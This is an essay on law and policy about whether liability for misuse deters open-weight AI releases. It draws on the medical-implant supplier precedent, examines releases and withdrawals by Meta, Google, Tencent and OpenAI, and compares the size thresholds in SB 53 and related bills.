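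Implant patents might also have fallen because frightened patients stopped wanting implants or because implant makers feared being sued themselves. Hospital records, which are fairly coarse, show no relative drop in implant operations. Foreign companies are a better check because, when selling in the United States, they faced the same patients and product liability law as American companies but could more easily buy materials elsewhere. Their implant patents fell by about 0.1 per category per year, compared with about 0.45 for American companies. The loss of suppliers was therefore probably the main cause, though the smaller foreign decline suggests it was not the only one.

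The implant figures only loosely fit Premise 3, which predicts that small developers suffer first. Relative to average output, patenting fell by about 18% among the six largest patent holders, which could afford to give suppliers guarantees. It fell by about 21% among holders of fewer than five patents, and by 38% among all holders of more than 40. The case better supports Timothy Lee's version of the premise, in which small developers are hurt because a large company stops supplying them, because DuPont lost only a trivial market while its customers suffered most of the harm.

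Galasso and Luo put that cost at $4.1 billion to $11.9 billion a year for pacemakers, cardiac catheters, and artificial hips and knees, but only as an illustration. They borrow estimates of a new device's value from data for 2009 to 2015, and they do not fully count the injuries that some of the lost devices would have caused.

### What followed the 1998 Act

Congress responded with the *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998*. Under the Act, a company that supplies materials or parts for an implant is not liable for harm the implant causes, unless it also made or sold the implant or what it supplied did not meet the buyer's specifications. Suppliers can ask a court to dismiss them from a case early, and patients can still sue the implant maker. The Act does not apply to claims over the silicone gel or envelope in breast implants (Walter and Richards, *The Biomaterials Access Assurance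 Act of 1998*, 1999).

In its findings, Congress acknowledged that courts had very rarely held suppliers liable and had generally ruled that they had no duty to check the safety of an implant. President Clinton's *Statement on Signing the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998* (1998) went further, saying that suppliers had never been found liable. A draft of that statement, the Domestic Policy Council's *Statement of the President* (1998), explains that suppliers feared defence costs far larger than their profits. So the Act mostly made it quicker and cheaper for suppliers to win cases they would probably have won anyway.

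A year after the Act, Clinica's *New law taking time to improve availability of biomaterials to device manufacturers* reported only a modest improvement in supplies. Galasso and Luo find that American implant patenting began to recover soon after the Act and returned to its earlier level relative to other devices within four or five years. It did not rise above that level, so inventors seem never to have made up for the missing inventions of the 1990s.

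The evidence that the Act caused the recovery is weaker than the evidence that the lawsuits caused the fall. The difference between the slump and the recovery is statistically significant only at the 10% level. Device makers had also spent years finding new materials and offering suppliers better guarantees. But suppliers got the protection Congress intended, winning all five cases in which they had invoked the Act by 2016.

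A similar rule for open weights would let a court dismiss the releaser early unless it had also built or sold the application that caused the harm. In the pill dispenser example, the court could quickly dismiss the university but not the dispenser company. If that company went bankrupt, as Vitek did, the injured user might recover nothing.

The rule would be harder to justify for models than for plastics. Implants, like vaccines and aircraft, have to satisfy a regulator, but many products built on open models do not. A specification is also harder to write for a language model than for a polymer, so courts would struggle to decide when a releaser had supplied a faulty model. In the bank fraud example, the only other defendant is a criminal whom the victims may never find.

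### Studies in which liability encouraged research

Other studies find that liability can increase research. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) examined large American manufacturers in the 1980s. Higher expected liability costs went with more product innovation when those costs were low to moderate, and the effect was negative only when they were very high. At the sample average, liability raised the ratio of research spending to sales by 15%. The likely reason is that a manufacturer can avoid lawsuits by designing a safer product. However, the study compares different companies and does not follow a change in the law, so companies with complicated, risky products may simply have spent more on both insurance and research.

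DuPont's implant business must have been far into the range where liability reduces innovation, since its legal bills were thousands of times its revenue. A free model release has no sales revenue, so any real chance of a lawsuit puts it in much the same position.

Holding the users of a technology liable can also encourage invention. Galasso and Luo's *Tort Reform and Innovation* found that medical device patenting fell in states that limited the liability of doctors and hospitals. Crotti (2016), in *Does Tort Reform Actually Stifle Medtech Innovation?*, puts the drop at 14%. It was largest in fields where malpractice claims were common, such as surgery and orthopedics, and the limits seem not to have affected patents of the highest and lowest quality. Doctors who expect to be sued want devices that make mistakes less likely, and inventors respond to that demand. By the same logic, liability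 for hospitals and banks that use AI could create demand for safer models, including open ones, though not among fraudsters.

Lawsuits against the makers of a product have more mixed effects. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, a 2024 working paper since published in a journal, Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a mass lawsuit, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to apply to the FDA to sell a new device in the same category as the one in the lawsuit. Competitors also introduced fewer devices in that category, though the effect was smaller. The decline did not spread to closely related categories, and it ended soon after the litigation did. The companies' patenting did not slow, and the devices they introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones.

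To test whether the lawsuits caused the decline, Galasso and Luo used a 2008 Supreme Court ruling that protected devices with the strictest kind of FDA approval from many state-law claims. Lawsuits over those devices fell, and the results supported the main finding. One reason companies delay a redesign is that plaintiffs can use it to argue that the original product was defective. An AI developer might have the same motive to delay releasing a model with better safeguards while defending an older one in court.

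Whether liability helps or hurts innovation depends a good deal on whom the plaintiffs sue. Device makers could redesign their products and earned enough to make that worthwhile. DuPont could not fix the implants and had almost no reason to keep supplying material for them. A large company that releases a model to promote its other business is like the device makers in that it can make the model safer before release, and like DuPont in that it cannot do so afterwards.

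### Releasers who earn nothing

None of these studies covered software or people who give their products away. They measured patents, research budgets and applications to sell devices, which would miss most of what the university group contributes. Speakers of a minority language could lose a useful model without any effect on patenting. Galasso and Luo suggest that AI and robotics may be vulnerable to the same kind of withdrawal, partly because many of the startups that build on a large supplier's technology would go bankrupt before they could pay damages. That is a reasonable extrapolation from implants, but they did not test it.

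DuPont's implant sales are the closest parallel in this research to a free release, since the company supplied device makers for decades at a negligible profit. It did so with no legal guarantee that patients would not sue, and it stopped only after hundreds did. Suppliers that had faced no suits then stopped too, to avoid ending up in DuPont's position. If those who release open models behave the same way, many will tolerate vague law for years, but one expensive case against a university could then persuade others to stop publishing, even if the university won.

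But plaintiffs' lawyers sued DuPont because it was rich and Vitek was bankrupt. For the same reason, a university is a more plausible target than a hobbyist, and its lawyers would probably see DuPont's history as a warning.

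## What has happened to open model releases

Since 2024, some AI developers have kept open models out of Europe, taken one off a website, or held back weights that people expected them to publish. Their stated reasons range from privacy law to safety. Developers have rarely been as direct as DuPont, which wrote to its customers and blamed legal costs when it stopped selling plastic to implant makers.

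### What would count as evidence

A convincing example of the chilling effect needs a developer that withheld, delayed or withdrew a model, or restricted it by licence or region. The developer should have given a legal reason, and no other motive should explain the decision equally well. The kind of law also matters, because the objection concerns damages for what strangers do with a model. Privacy law can also deter a release, but removing liability for misuse would not bring that release back.

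Models that are never released are hard to count. Suppose 800 groups publish a model this year and 1,000 would do so next year, but a new law deters 100 of them. The total still rises to 900, so the law appears to have done no harm. Galasso and Luo avoided this problem by comparing implants with other medical devices. Open models have no obvious comparison group, because a law on releases tends to apply to all of them at once.

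Hugging Face's total of almost two million models can't settle the matter either, because a running total would keep growing even if a law halved the number of new uploads. It also counts a hobbyist's compressed copy the same as the original. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* counts 151,448 models derived from Qwen, the model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba's decision to publish Qwen therefore probably added more to the total than thousands of university groups could have. A better count would include only newly trained models and compare places that a law covers with places that it doesn't. Nobody seems to have published one for any AI law. There is also little liability law to test so far, since SB 1047 never took effect and the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025, rely on regulators and fines.

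Lawson asked open-source programmers directly about the Cyber Resilience Act. A similar survey of people who train models would help, but there seems to be none, so their reasons for releasing or withholding models have to come from company statements, licence terms and press reports.

Company statements can overstate or understate how much liability deters releases. A company that wants a law changed gains by blaming the law for a missing product, even if the real reason was commercial. But a company that does fear damages has a reason to keep quiet about it, because saying it withheld one model for fear of lawsuits might help people suing over another. Its lawyers would probably prefer it to cite safety. Safety concerns and fear of lawsuits also overlap, since liability works by making developers care about harm to strangers.

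### Meta's multimodal models and the EU

Meta's treatment of Europe comes closest to meeting this standard. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported in July that the company would withhold its next multimodal Llama model, which handles images, audio and video as well as text, from customers in the EU. Meta blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment".

The main problem was privacy law. In May 2024 Meta announced that it would train models on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and it sent EU users more than two billion notifications with a way to opt out. In June it was ordered to pause the training, and a couple of weeks later privacy regulators sent it dozens of questions. Axios attributes the decision to this dispute under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and not to the AI Act. heise online's *Meta*, a German report on the same statement, describes the legal cause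 as less clear.

Meta planned to launch the model in Britain, whose privacy law is nearly identical to the GDPR, because it did not see the same uncertainty there. A Meta representative complained that EU regulators took much longer than others to interpret existing law. Since the company and the model were the same and the laws nearly so, the main remaining difference was how predictable the regulators were. This fits Baker and Raskolnikov's view that large companies will accept an unfavorable rule if it is clear.

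Meta also seems to have been bargaining. The pause had presumably kept Europeans' posts out of the model, so it is hard to see why publishing it would have broken the rule in dispute. Meta still planned to offer a larger, text-only Llama 3 in the EU, although training on written posts raises much the same legal question. Photographs may be harder to handle under privacy law, but Axios reports no such explanation from Meta. Withholding a popular product put pressure on the regulators Meta was arguing with at the time. Real uncertainty and lobbying probably both played a part.

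Meta's licence terms for Llama 3.2 included an acceptable use policy that denied rights to any multimodal model to people domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*, a blog post by Durner from that time, reports that Hugging Face's pages for the models also blocked downloads from the EU. Llama 3.3 came with the same clause, although its 70-billion-parameter model handled only text, as Meta confirmed when a user, ptrdvn, asked about the clause in *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?* on Hugging Face.

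Meta included the clause again in its terms for Llama 4. The clause let Europeans use finished products that contained a multimodal model, so a European business could buy one from an American company but could not build its own. Meta explains in its FAQ that someone who lives in the EU and works directly for a company outside it may use the models for that job, but not for their own purposes.

A Spanish university, for example, had no right to fine-tune one of these models to read handwritten Basque records, while a university in Wales could do the same for Welsh. A fraudster in Spain could get a copy from someone abroad and ignore the licence. The restriction therefore burdened lawful users considerably and did very little to prevent harm, as predicted in premise 4 of the objection.

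Meta has since relaxed its position. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) says that it placed Muse Spark, the closed successor to Llama, on the EU market on 8 April 2026. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that in August Meta published a smaller multimodal model, Muse Glimmer, under the Apache 2.0 licence. That licence grants rights worldwide, so the Spanish university could fine-tune Muse Glimmer. The change is consistent with Meta's claim that the problem was uncertainty, which may have eased with time. Meta could also have changed its position because it had lost ground to rivals and wanted as many users as possible.

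### Other licences that leave regions out

The Chinese company Tencent has excluded more places than Meta did. The licence for its HunyuanVideo model, released in December 2024, "does not apply in the European Union, United Kingdom and South Korea". Tencent (2025) used the same words in the licence for an image model, Hunyuan Image 3.0, the following September. The clause gives no reason for the exclusions.

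Privacy regulators are probably not why Tencent excluded Britain, because Meta found them easier to deal with there. AI regulation does not fully explain the exclusion either, since Britain has no general AI statute. Fear of damages fits the list of excluded places worst, because a company worried about lawsuits like those against DuPont would think first of the United States, which Tencent did not exclude. Tencent may, however, have valued American users too much to lose them.

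The clause worried some of the people it excluded. In *Hunyuan License?*, a post on a forum for users of image and video models, Arunderan, who was writing from the EU, asked whether they could upload videos made with HunyuanVideo to YouTube or sell them. They had heard a rumour that a well-known video maker had taken down a video because of the licence. The rumour may be false, but the question shows how a releaser's cautious exclusion can chill harmless uses by people who doubt those uses are lawful and have no legal department to ask.

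Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image models, chose to adapt its terms instead. It wrote *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2026) for EU customers who run certain FLUX models on their own machines. That legal work is worthwhile because the company has commercial customers. A university group that gives its model away might find it easier to copy Tencent's sentence.

### Google's Gemma and a senator's complaint

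In late October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee complained to Google that Gemma, its family of open-weight models, had invented an allegation of sexual misconduct against her. The model had given the wrong year, 1987, for her state senate campaign and linked to news articles that did not exist. On October 31, Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, its website for AI developers.

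*ICYMI in TechCrunch* (2025), a press release from the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, reprints a news report in which Google explains that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions. "We never intended this to be a consumer tool or model," the company wrote. Analytics Insight's *Google Pulls Gemma AI After Marsha Blackburn Defamation Storm* adds that Google limited access "to prevent this confusion". Google did not mention the law in its explanation. Developers could still use Gemma through Google's API.

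They could also still use the weights. Blackburn complained about this in a second letter on November 21, published in her office's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025). She pointed out that developers had already put the same weights into hundreds of applications, which were unaffected by Gemma's removal from one website. She also wrote that more than 200 million people had downloaded the model, though that figure probably counts downloads, not people. She demanded that Google shut its models down until it could control them, but nobody could do that for a model that had already been downloaded so widely.

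Google did face a claim for damages. On October 22, nine days before the removal, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued it for defamation in Delaware over false statements by its AI tools, including Gemma. The complaint lists 22 statements from August to October 2025, including that he had a criminal record and took part in the January 6 riot at the Capitol. On July 24, 2026, Judge Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, refused to dismiss the case. At that stage, Delaware courts ask only whether a claim could possibly succeed, and Google had assumed for the sake of argument that an AI's output can be defamatory. The ruling is therefore weak evidence of who will win, but Google must keep paying for its defence, as DuPont did.

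The judge refers to all the products together as "Google AI", without separating open weights from the chatbots Google runs itself. The distinction could become important, because a public figure must prove that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. To meet that standard, Starbuck argues that he warned Google repeatedly from 2023 onwards. A company that receives such a warning can change a chatbot on its own servers. It can also publish a corrected version of an open model, but it can't correct the copies people have already downloaded. Google would have a good argument, though, that whoever runs a copy publishes its output.

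Google seems to have acted mainly because of the publicity, since the removal closely followed a senator's letter, though the lawsuit may have contributed. The weights stayed public and only a hosted version disappeared, so this was not a withheld release. Ramakrishnan suspected that liability might favor open release over hosting, and Google's choice is a small example of this pattern, though the company kept hosting the model for developers.

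### Muse Spark, closed in April and opened in October

Meta has made the most prominent move away from openly releasing its best models. It began publishing the weights of its Llama models in February 2023, and in 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, expected future versions to become the most advanced in the industry. A year later he warned that very powerful AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", according to *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models*. Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 but kept its weights private.

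eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI* reports that the company cited safety concerns. Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model*, which reprints a New York Times article, gives a commercial explanation instead: Meta turned to a closed model after it fell behind Anthropic and OpenAI. The two are compatible, but neither is a legal reason.

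The closure lasted just over six months. On August 10 Meta released Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters and runs on a single consumer graphics card, and promised to open a version of Muse Spark, which it did on October 15. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. It can run on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers.

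American liability law did not obviously improve for releasers between April and October, and the Delaware ruling in July went against a developer. But the competition changed in July, when Chinese startups released powerful open models, which alarmed American companies and divided officials in Washington over whether to restrict them. In *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. 'restrictions'*, Nolan (2026) suggests that Meta also wanted to regain momentum and reassure investors. These motives explain both the closure and the reopening, whereas fear of lawsuits would explain at most the closure.

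Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay alongside Muse Glimmer, asking Washington to remove "the hurdles" facing American open models. His specific complaint, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse Glimmer and presses Washington on open-weight AI*, was that American laboratories must obey more restrictions on training data than foreign ones, though the essay was a good opportunity to complain about liability for misuse. The Next Web calls the model partly a "lobbying prop", and a company may well exaggerate the legal cost of such rules. The rules would make an American model weaker or more expensive whether or not its developer published the weights, so they don't explain why a company would train a model and then keep it closed.

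Meta says it gave the open version extra safety training because open weights carry their own risks, and that the model met its framework's thresholds for release. It has also promised its independent board the power to approve the safety criteria for releases, as Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports. These steps look like taking more care, which releasers would not choose to do according to premise 2 of the objection. It is uncertain how much the extra training achieves, because users can remove it by fine-tuning, and Meta published the weights before its full evaluation report was ready.

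### Revenue, distillation and safety

Most leading American companies had no open release to cancel. Nolan notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep their most advanced models closed and sell access to them, and that Meta adopted open weights in 2023 partly to set itself apart from such competitors. Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047 a year later, so the bill cannot have caused the three companies' policy, though fear of ordinary negligence suits might have added to their commercial reasons for it.

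Even Meta's open models increasingly come with commercial conditions. The licence for Muse Spark Open has "limited commercial terms" under which many developers, but evidently not all, can use the model for free. According to figures cited by the Manhattan Institute, 81% of Chinese releases and 29% of American releases above 20 billion parameters carry the permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT licence. This gap is not a good measure of legal fear, because both licences already disclaim the author's liability and a company that wants to charge its largest users has an obvious reason to choose a stricter one.

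Companies also fear distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Meta distilled Muse Glimmer from its own Muse Spark, but a competitor can do the same without permission. When the stronger model runs only on its owner's servers, the owner can watch for suspicious accounts and close them. It can't do this for copies that others run from published weights. The Manhattan Institute cites this as part of the reason American laboratories do not release even their older models, which presumably earn them little. It adds that the White House's science adviser has accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model to build its open model Kimi K3. The institute does not claim to have asked the laboratories, and it has a reason to stress the problem because it wants Congress to offer them antitrust protection in exchange for regular open releases.

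Safety policies are the other common explanation. Many large developers have published rules that require them to add safeguards to a model or withhold it if its dangerous capabilities cross a threshold. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project, that nearly all of these policies cover cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release over cybersecurity concerns, even as a hosted service it could have monitored. A company that won't sell monitored access to a model for safety reasons has even more reason not to publish the weights.

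Liability may still have influenced decisions to keep models closed. Lawyers help write companies' safety policies, and a catastrophe would bring lawsuits as well as deaths. But concern about liability always accompanies other motives, and the same models might have stayed closed without it, so these decisions can't provide the evidence that opponents of liability need.

### Releases that went ahead

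OpenAI, which had long kept its leading models closed, released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, the month the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply. According to Zhang, in OpenAI's own tests before release, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's best closed models on practical laboratory problems relevant to biological weapons. The best models on that test came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that the release could add to biological risk, published the finding and released the model anyway.

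If fear of damages were going to stop any open release, it should have stopped this one. OpenAI had plenty of money to lose, strangers could remove the model's safeguards, and the company had created a document that victims could use against it in court. OpenAI could argue in its defence that the release added little risk, because open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot had scored about as well. The release is strong evidence that ordinary negligence law does not keep a large developer from publishing a model when similar ones are already available. It is weaker evidence about a model clearly ahead of every open rival.

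Chinese developers have also continued to publish open models. According to Hugging Face figures reported by the Manhattan Institute, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads between February 2025 and February 2026, and American models for 36.5%. Longpre and colleagues, who counted only newer models, also put China slightly ahead. In almost every month of 2026, the largest Chinese open model had more parameters than the largest American one.

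These figures show that users still have plenty of open models, so a withdrawal by American companies is less likely to leave the public without any. They are weaker evidence about how liability affects those who release models. A victim in Ohio would find it hard to collect damages from a Chinese startup with no American assets, so the startup has little reason to consider American tort law. Tencent's licences show, however, that a Chinese company can be cautious about foreign law.

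### Whether anyone withheld weights for fear of damages

No developer in these cases said it held a model back because of the risk of damages for misuse. That is fairly informative about the largest companies, because Meta, Google and OpenAI lobby governments constantly and gain by blaming the law for anything they don't release. Meta blamed privacy regulators in 2024 and training-data rules in 2026, so it evidently complains about the laws that bother it. If liability for misuse had stopped one of its models, the public would probably have heard about it, even if lawyers had urged caution. Under the law as it stood in 2026, premise 2 looks false for these companies, or true only rarely.

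The same lack of public reports is very weak evidence about small releasers. If the university group asked its lawyers about the minority-language model and then dropped the plan, it would issue no statement and no reporter would call. Every case here involves a large company, partly because those are the companies journalists cover.

The cases also don't show how companies would respond to stricter liability, which is what the bills' opponents worried about. OpenAI released gpt-oss under negligence law and might have decided differently under strict liability.

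The best-documented chilling effect on open models is Meta's exclusion of the EU, which happened because regulators had not yet explained how an existing law applied. It supports the case for clear rules much more than the case for no rules. A better test of liability itself begins on 9 December 2026, when the EU's new product liability rules start to cover models that companies supply commercially. Meta allowed Europeans to use Muse Glimmer in August. If Meta excluded them again in its next licence and gave liability for defects as the reason, that would be stronger evidence for the objection than anything developers have done so far.

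## Small developers, large companies and rules with size thresholds

Premise 3 of the objection is that small and non-commercial releasers withdraw first, which would leave AI to the companies that already dominate it. The older cases give this little support, since Wyeth, Cessna and DuPont were all large when they stopped selling. But liability could favor large AI companies in three ways. Legal work costs a small firm about as much as a large one. Insurers may refuse small firms. And if large companies stop publishing models, small developers lose the free models they build on, even if the law exempts small developers.

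### Fixed costs, insurance and whom plaintiffs sue

Suppose two companies each publish a model, a startup with $10 million in yearly revenue and a large company with $20 billion. Each needs $1 million of legal advice, testing records and documentation to be able to defend the release later. That is 10% of the startup's revenue and 0.005% of the large company's.

Damages grow with use, so they burden small and large developers more evenly than fixed costs do. If misuse costs a publisher an average of 20 cents per download, a startup with 1 million downloads can expect to pay $200,000, and a large company with 100 million downloads $20 million. Adding a fixed cost of $1 million for each raises the total to $1.20 per download for the startup and 21 cents for the large company, so the startup's whole disadvantage comes from the fixed cost.

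Opponents of liability usually prefer negligence to strict liability, and the $50 million example supports that preference for releasers who keep little of a model's benefit. But a releaser needs records and expert witnesses to defeat a negligence claim by showing how careful it was. Under strict liability, care is no defence, so there is less to document. A startup that charges for its product might therefore find strict liability cheaper, as long as the possible harms are small enough for it to pay.

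Insurance also matters more to the startup, because it can't pay most judgments out of its own funds as a company with $20 billion in revenue can. Its business customers may want proof of cover before they sign a contract. Startups could therefore lose sales because of the new exclusions for generative AI, even if nobody sues them. Nobody knows how many insurers use the exclusions, so it is hard to tell how often this happens.

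Plaintiffs, however, tend to sue large companies, because their lawyers look for defendants who can pay. Patients sued DuPont after Vitek went bankrupt. Robby Starbuck sued Google over Gemma, although hundreds of other developers had put the same weights into their applications. The twelve suits that a California court coordinated in 2026 were all against OpenAI. A small firm also cannot lose more than it owns, which gives it an advantage over a rich competitor that grows with the danger of the model. This is bad for potential victims, but it weakens the claim that liability entrenches incumbents.

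Size is therefore a poor guide to who would stop publishing, and a university may well give up before a startup does.

### What data protection law did to small firms

The GDPR provides some of the best evidence that legal burdens can concentrate a market. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg compared the outside vendors that websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics before and after the law took effect in 2018. Websites dropped vendors and were more likely to drop small ones, so the relative share of the largest vendors, including Google, rose. Most of the overall change had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted among advertising vendors. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen and colleagues found that many apps left Google's app store after the law took effect and that developers launched far fewer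 new ones.

In the vendor study, websites dropped small vendors, which suggests that a law can hurt small firms through their customers as well as through their own legal costs. A website that shares visitors' data has to answer for what its vendors do, so each extra vendor adds risk, and a well-known one with a large legal department looks safer. A hospital that might have to pay for a chatbot's mistakes would probably choose its supplier in the same way, even if the law exempted small suppliers completely.

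But the GDPR is regulation, and although people can claim damages under it, most of its burden comes from consent notices, records and legal reviews that are required whether or not anyone is harmed. These are fixed costs, like those that weighed on the startup above. The studies are therefore better evidence about laws that require audits and paperwork, such as SB 1047, than about negligence liability, which costs nothing until somebody sues. Some of the apps that left may also have handled data badly, in which case legislators would have wanted them gone. Removing an app from the store also stops new users from getting it, whereas an open model stays available on other people's computers.

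### The models that small developers build on

The third route can affect small developers whatever their own legal position, because a larger company that supplies them may withdraw. Timothy Lee raised this concern in 2024 about startups that build on Llama, and it happened to implant makers when DuPont stopped supplying them.

Suppose a damages rule covers only companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The university group with the minority-language model is exempt. But it probably built that model by taking a large company's open model and training it further on texts in the minority language, because that costs thousands of dollars, while training from scratch costs millions. If the large company decides that publishing is no longer worth the risk, the group will have to build its next model from a worse one.

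How much worse off the university would be depends on who else publishes open models. Chinese developers now account for a larger share of downloads than American ones, so if American developers stopped releasing models, the university would still have a good substitute for most purposes. Its loss would be the difference between the two models in the language it needs, which could be large if only one company had included that language.

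A Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, could make this substitute harder to get. It would apply product liability to AI systems, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* says foreign developers would have to name an agent in the United States who could receive lawsuits. A foreign developer that failed to do so could not deploy any AI system in the country, and the attorney general could ask a court to enforce this. An agent is a trivial expense for Alibaba, but a Swiss university, or a student in Brazil who uploads a model to Hugging Face, would have a reason to block American downloads instead, as Tencent did with Europe. Without the rule, victims would find foreign developers very hard to sue, but it would mostly burden foreign releasers with no American business and the Americans who use their models.

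### Size thresholds after SB 1047

SB 1047's thresholds left universities and small fine-tuners outside the bill. Legislators have since kept similar thresholds and mostly changed them to exempt more developers. Senator Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in California in 2025. Its July 2025 version defined a large developer as anyone who had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed adding a revenue floor of $100 million a year "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". The enacted law applies its heaviest duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

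New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also sort developers by size, and the approach has spread to federal proposals. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft from June 2026, with the recent state laws and finds that its duties for frontier developers and large frontier developers are largely the same as those in the state laws.

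| Measure | Size test | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations; heaviest duties above $500 million revenue | In force |
| Utah HB 286 | Over 10^26 operations; heaviest duties from $500 million revenue | Died in the state senate |
| FRONTIER Act (House) | Over 10^26 operations | One sponsor is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act (House) | Over $100 million of computing and at least $500 million revenue from the system | In committee |
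| Anthropic's framework | Very large models, plus $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion AI research spending | Draft bill in circulation |

None of these rules would make a releaser pay damages because a stranger misused its model. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and only the attorney general can seek a penalty. The committee stressed that the July version set no standards for the plans, so a company could comply by honestly describing weak precautions. Compliance is a small fixed cost for a large company, which explains why SB 53 provoked much less alarm about open models than SB 1047 had. The California Senate passed SB 53 by a vote of 37–0.

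SB 53 had applied for more than nine months when Meta published Muse Spark Open in October 2026. Meta easily exceeds the law's revenue threshold, and a model that large probably took more than 10^26 operations to train. So a disclosure law did not stop the largest American open release of the year, but that is weak evidence of how a damages rule would have affected it.

Generous thresholds do not always win over a bill's opponents. Utah's HB 286 would almost certainly have exempted nearly every university, startup and hobbyist in the state. Yet in February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A state House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it later died in the Senate.

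### Where thresholds fail

As computing gets cheaper and training methods improve, a threshold set at a fixed number of training operations starts to cover developers with less money and to miss dangerous models. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million today and the price of computing halves every three years, the same training run will cost $25 million in six years, which a group of universities with government funding could afford. The FRONTIER Act might then apply to them. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the act as covering only developers above 10^26 operations. If training methods also improve, so that in six years a developer can match today's largest models with a quarter of the operations, that developer would use 2.5×10^25 operations and fall below the threshold, even though its model would be as capable as the ones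 that worried legislators.

If officials can change a size threshold, developers may not know in advance whether the law will apply to them. The July 2025 version of SB 53 handled this trade-off carefully. It let the attorney general redefine "large developer" from 2027, after hearing from academics, the open-source community and others, with a preference for definitions that developers could check before training. The attorney general could not add poorly funded developers, or ones well behind the frontier, without a new law, but had to report to the Legislature with a proposal if such developers came to pose a catastrophic risk. These limits would have firmly protected small releasers, but they would also have delayed state action on a cheap but dangerous model.

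Revenue tests are stable, but they fit open weights badly. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would require covered companies to be able to shut down their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The Act would cover an operator that offers a system to others only if it had earned at least $500 million from that system the year before. Someone who gives a model away earns nothing from it directly, so the Act would mostly not cover free releases. That may be sensible for a shutdown duty, since developers can't shut down open weights they have released. But if a damages law used the same test, it would exempt Meta's free models along with a university's.

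According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's framework covers a developer of very large models that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, even if its AI revenue is small. The framework would therefore cover a well-funded laboratory that publishes everything for free, but not a reckless one with a small research budget.

Fine-tuning raises a different difficulty because legislators have to decide whose computing counts. Suppose a company publishes a base model trained with 8×10^25 operations, and a startup trains it further with 3×10^25, for a total of 1.1×10^26. If the law adds the two together, the startup is over the threshold after doing about a quarter of the work. If the law counts each developer's computing separately, neither is over it, and nobody has duties for the finished model. When the base model is already over the threshold,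 adding the two would make a student who fine-tunes it in an evening a frontier developer. SB 1047 dealt with this by giving fine-tuners a separate threshold and a $10 million floor, but this came with the confused definition of derivatives described earlier.

Some senators want to define coverage by what a model can do. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of October 2026 proposes federal standards for systems "capable of causing catastrophic harm", with audits before release. This would answer Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 did not cover small but dangerous models. But a developer may need to test a model before it knows whether the law covers it, and a university would have to pay for those tests too. Jeremy Howard's objection to the first version of SB 1047, which could cover a model on performance alone,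 would apply again. A cheap screening test for a few capabilities, perhaps run by a government laboratory, might solve most of this problem.

These defects all concern who falls on which side of the threshold, and better drafting could reduce them. The third route would remain even if the threshold were perfectly drawn, because the companies whose free models other developers build on are above it. Raising the threshold until Meta is exempt would protect the supply of open models, but it would also exempt the releases most likely to do serious damage.

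### Exemptions for people who lack control

Another way to spare open releasers is to limit their duties to what they can control. The July 2025 version of SB 53 required a large developer to say how it would monitor for serious incidents "to the extent that the foundation model is controlled" by that developer, so it did not require developers to monitor copies of published weights that they no longer controlled. The committee also proposed that developers disclose whether they could still shut a model down, and emphasised that, unlike under SB 1047, they would not have to keep that ability.

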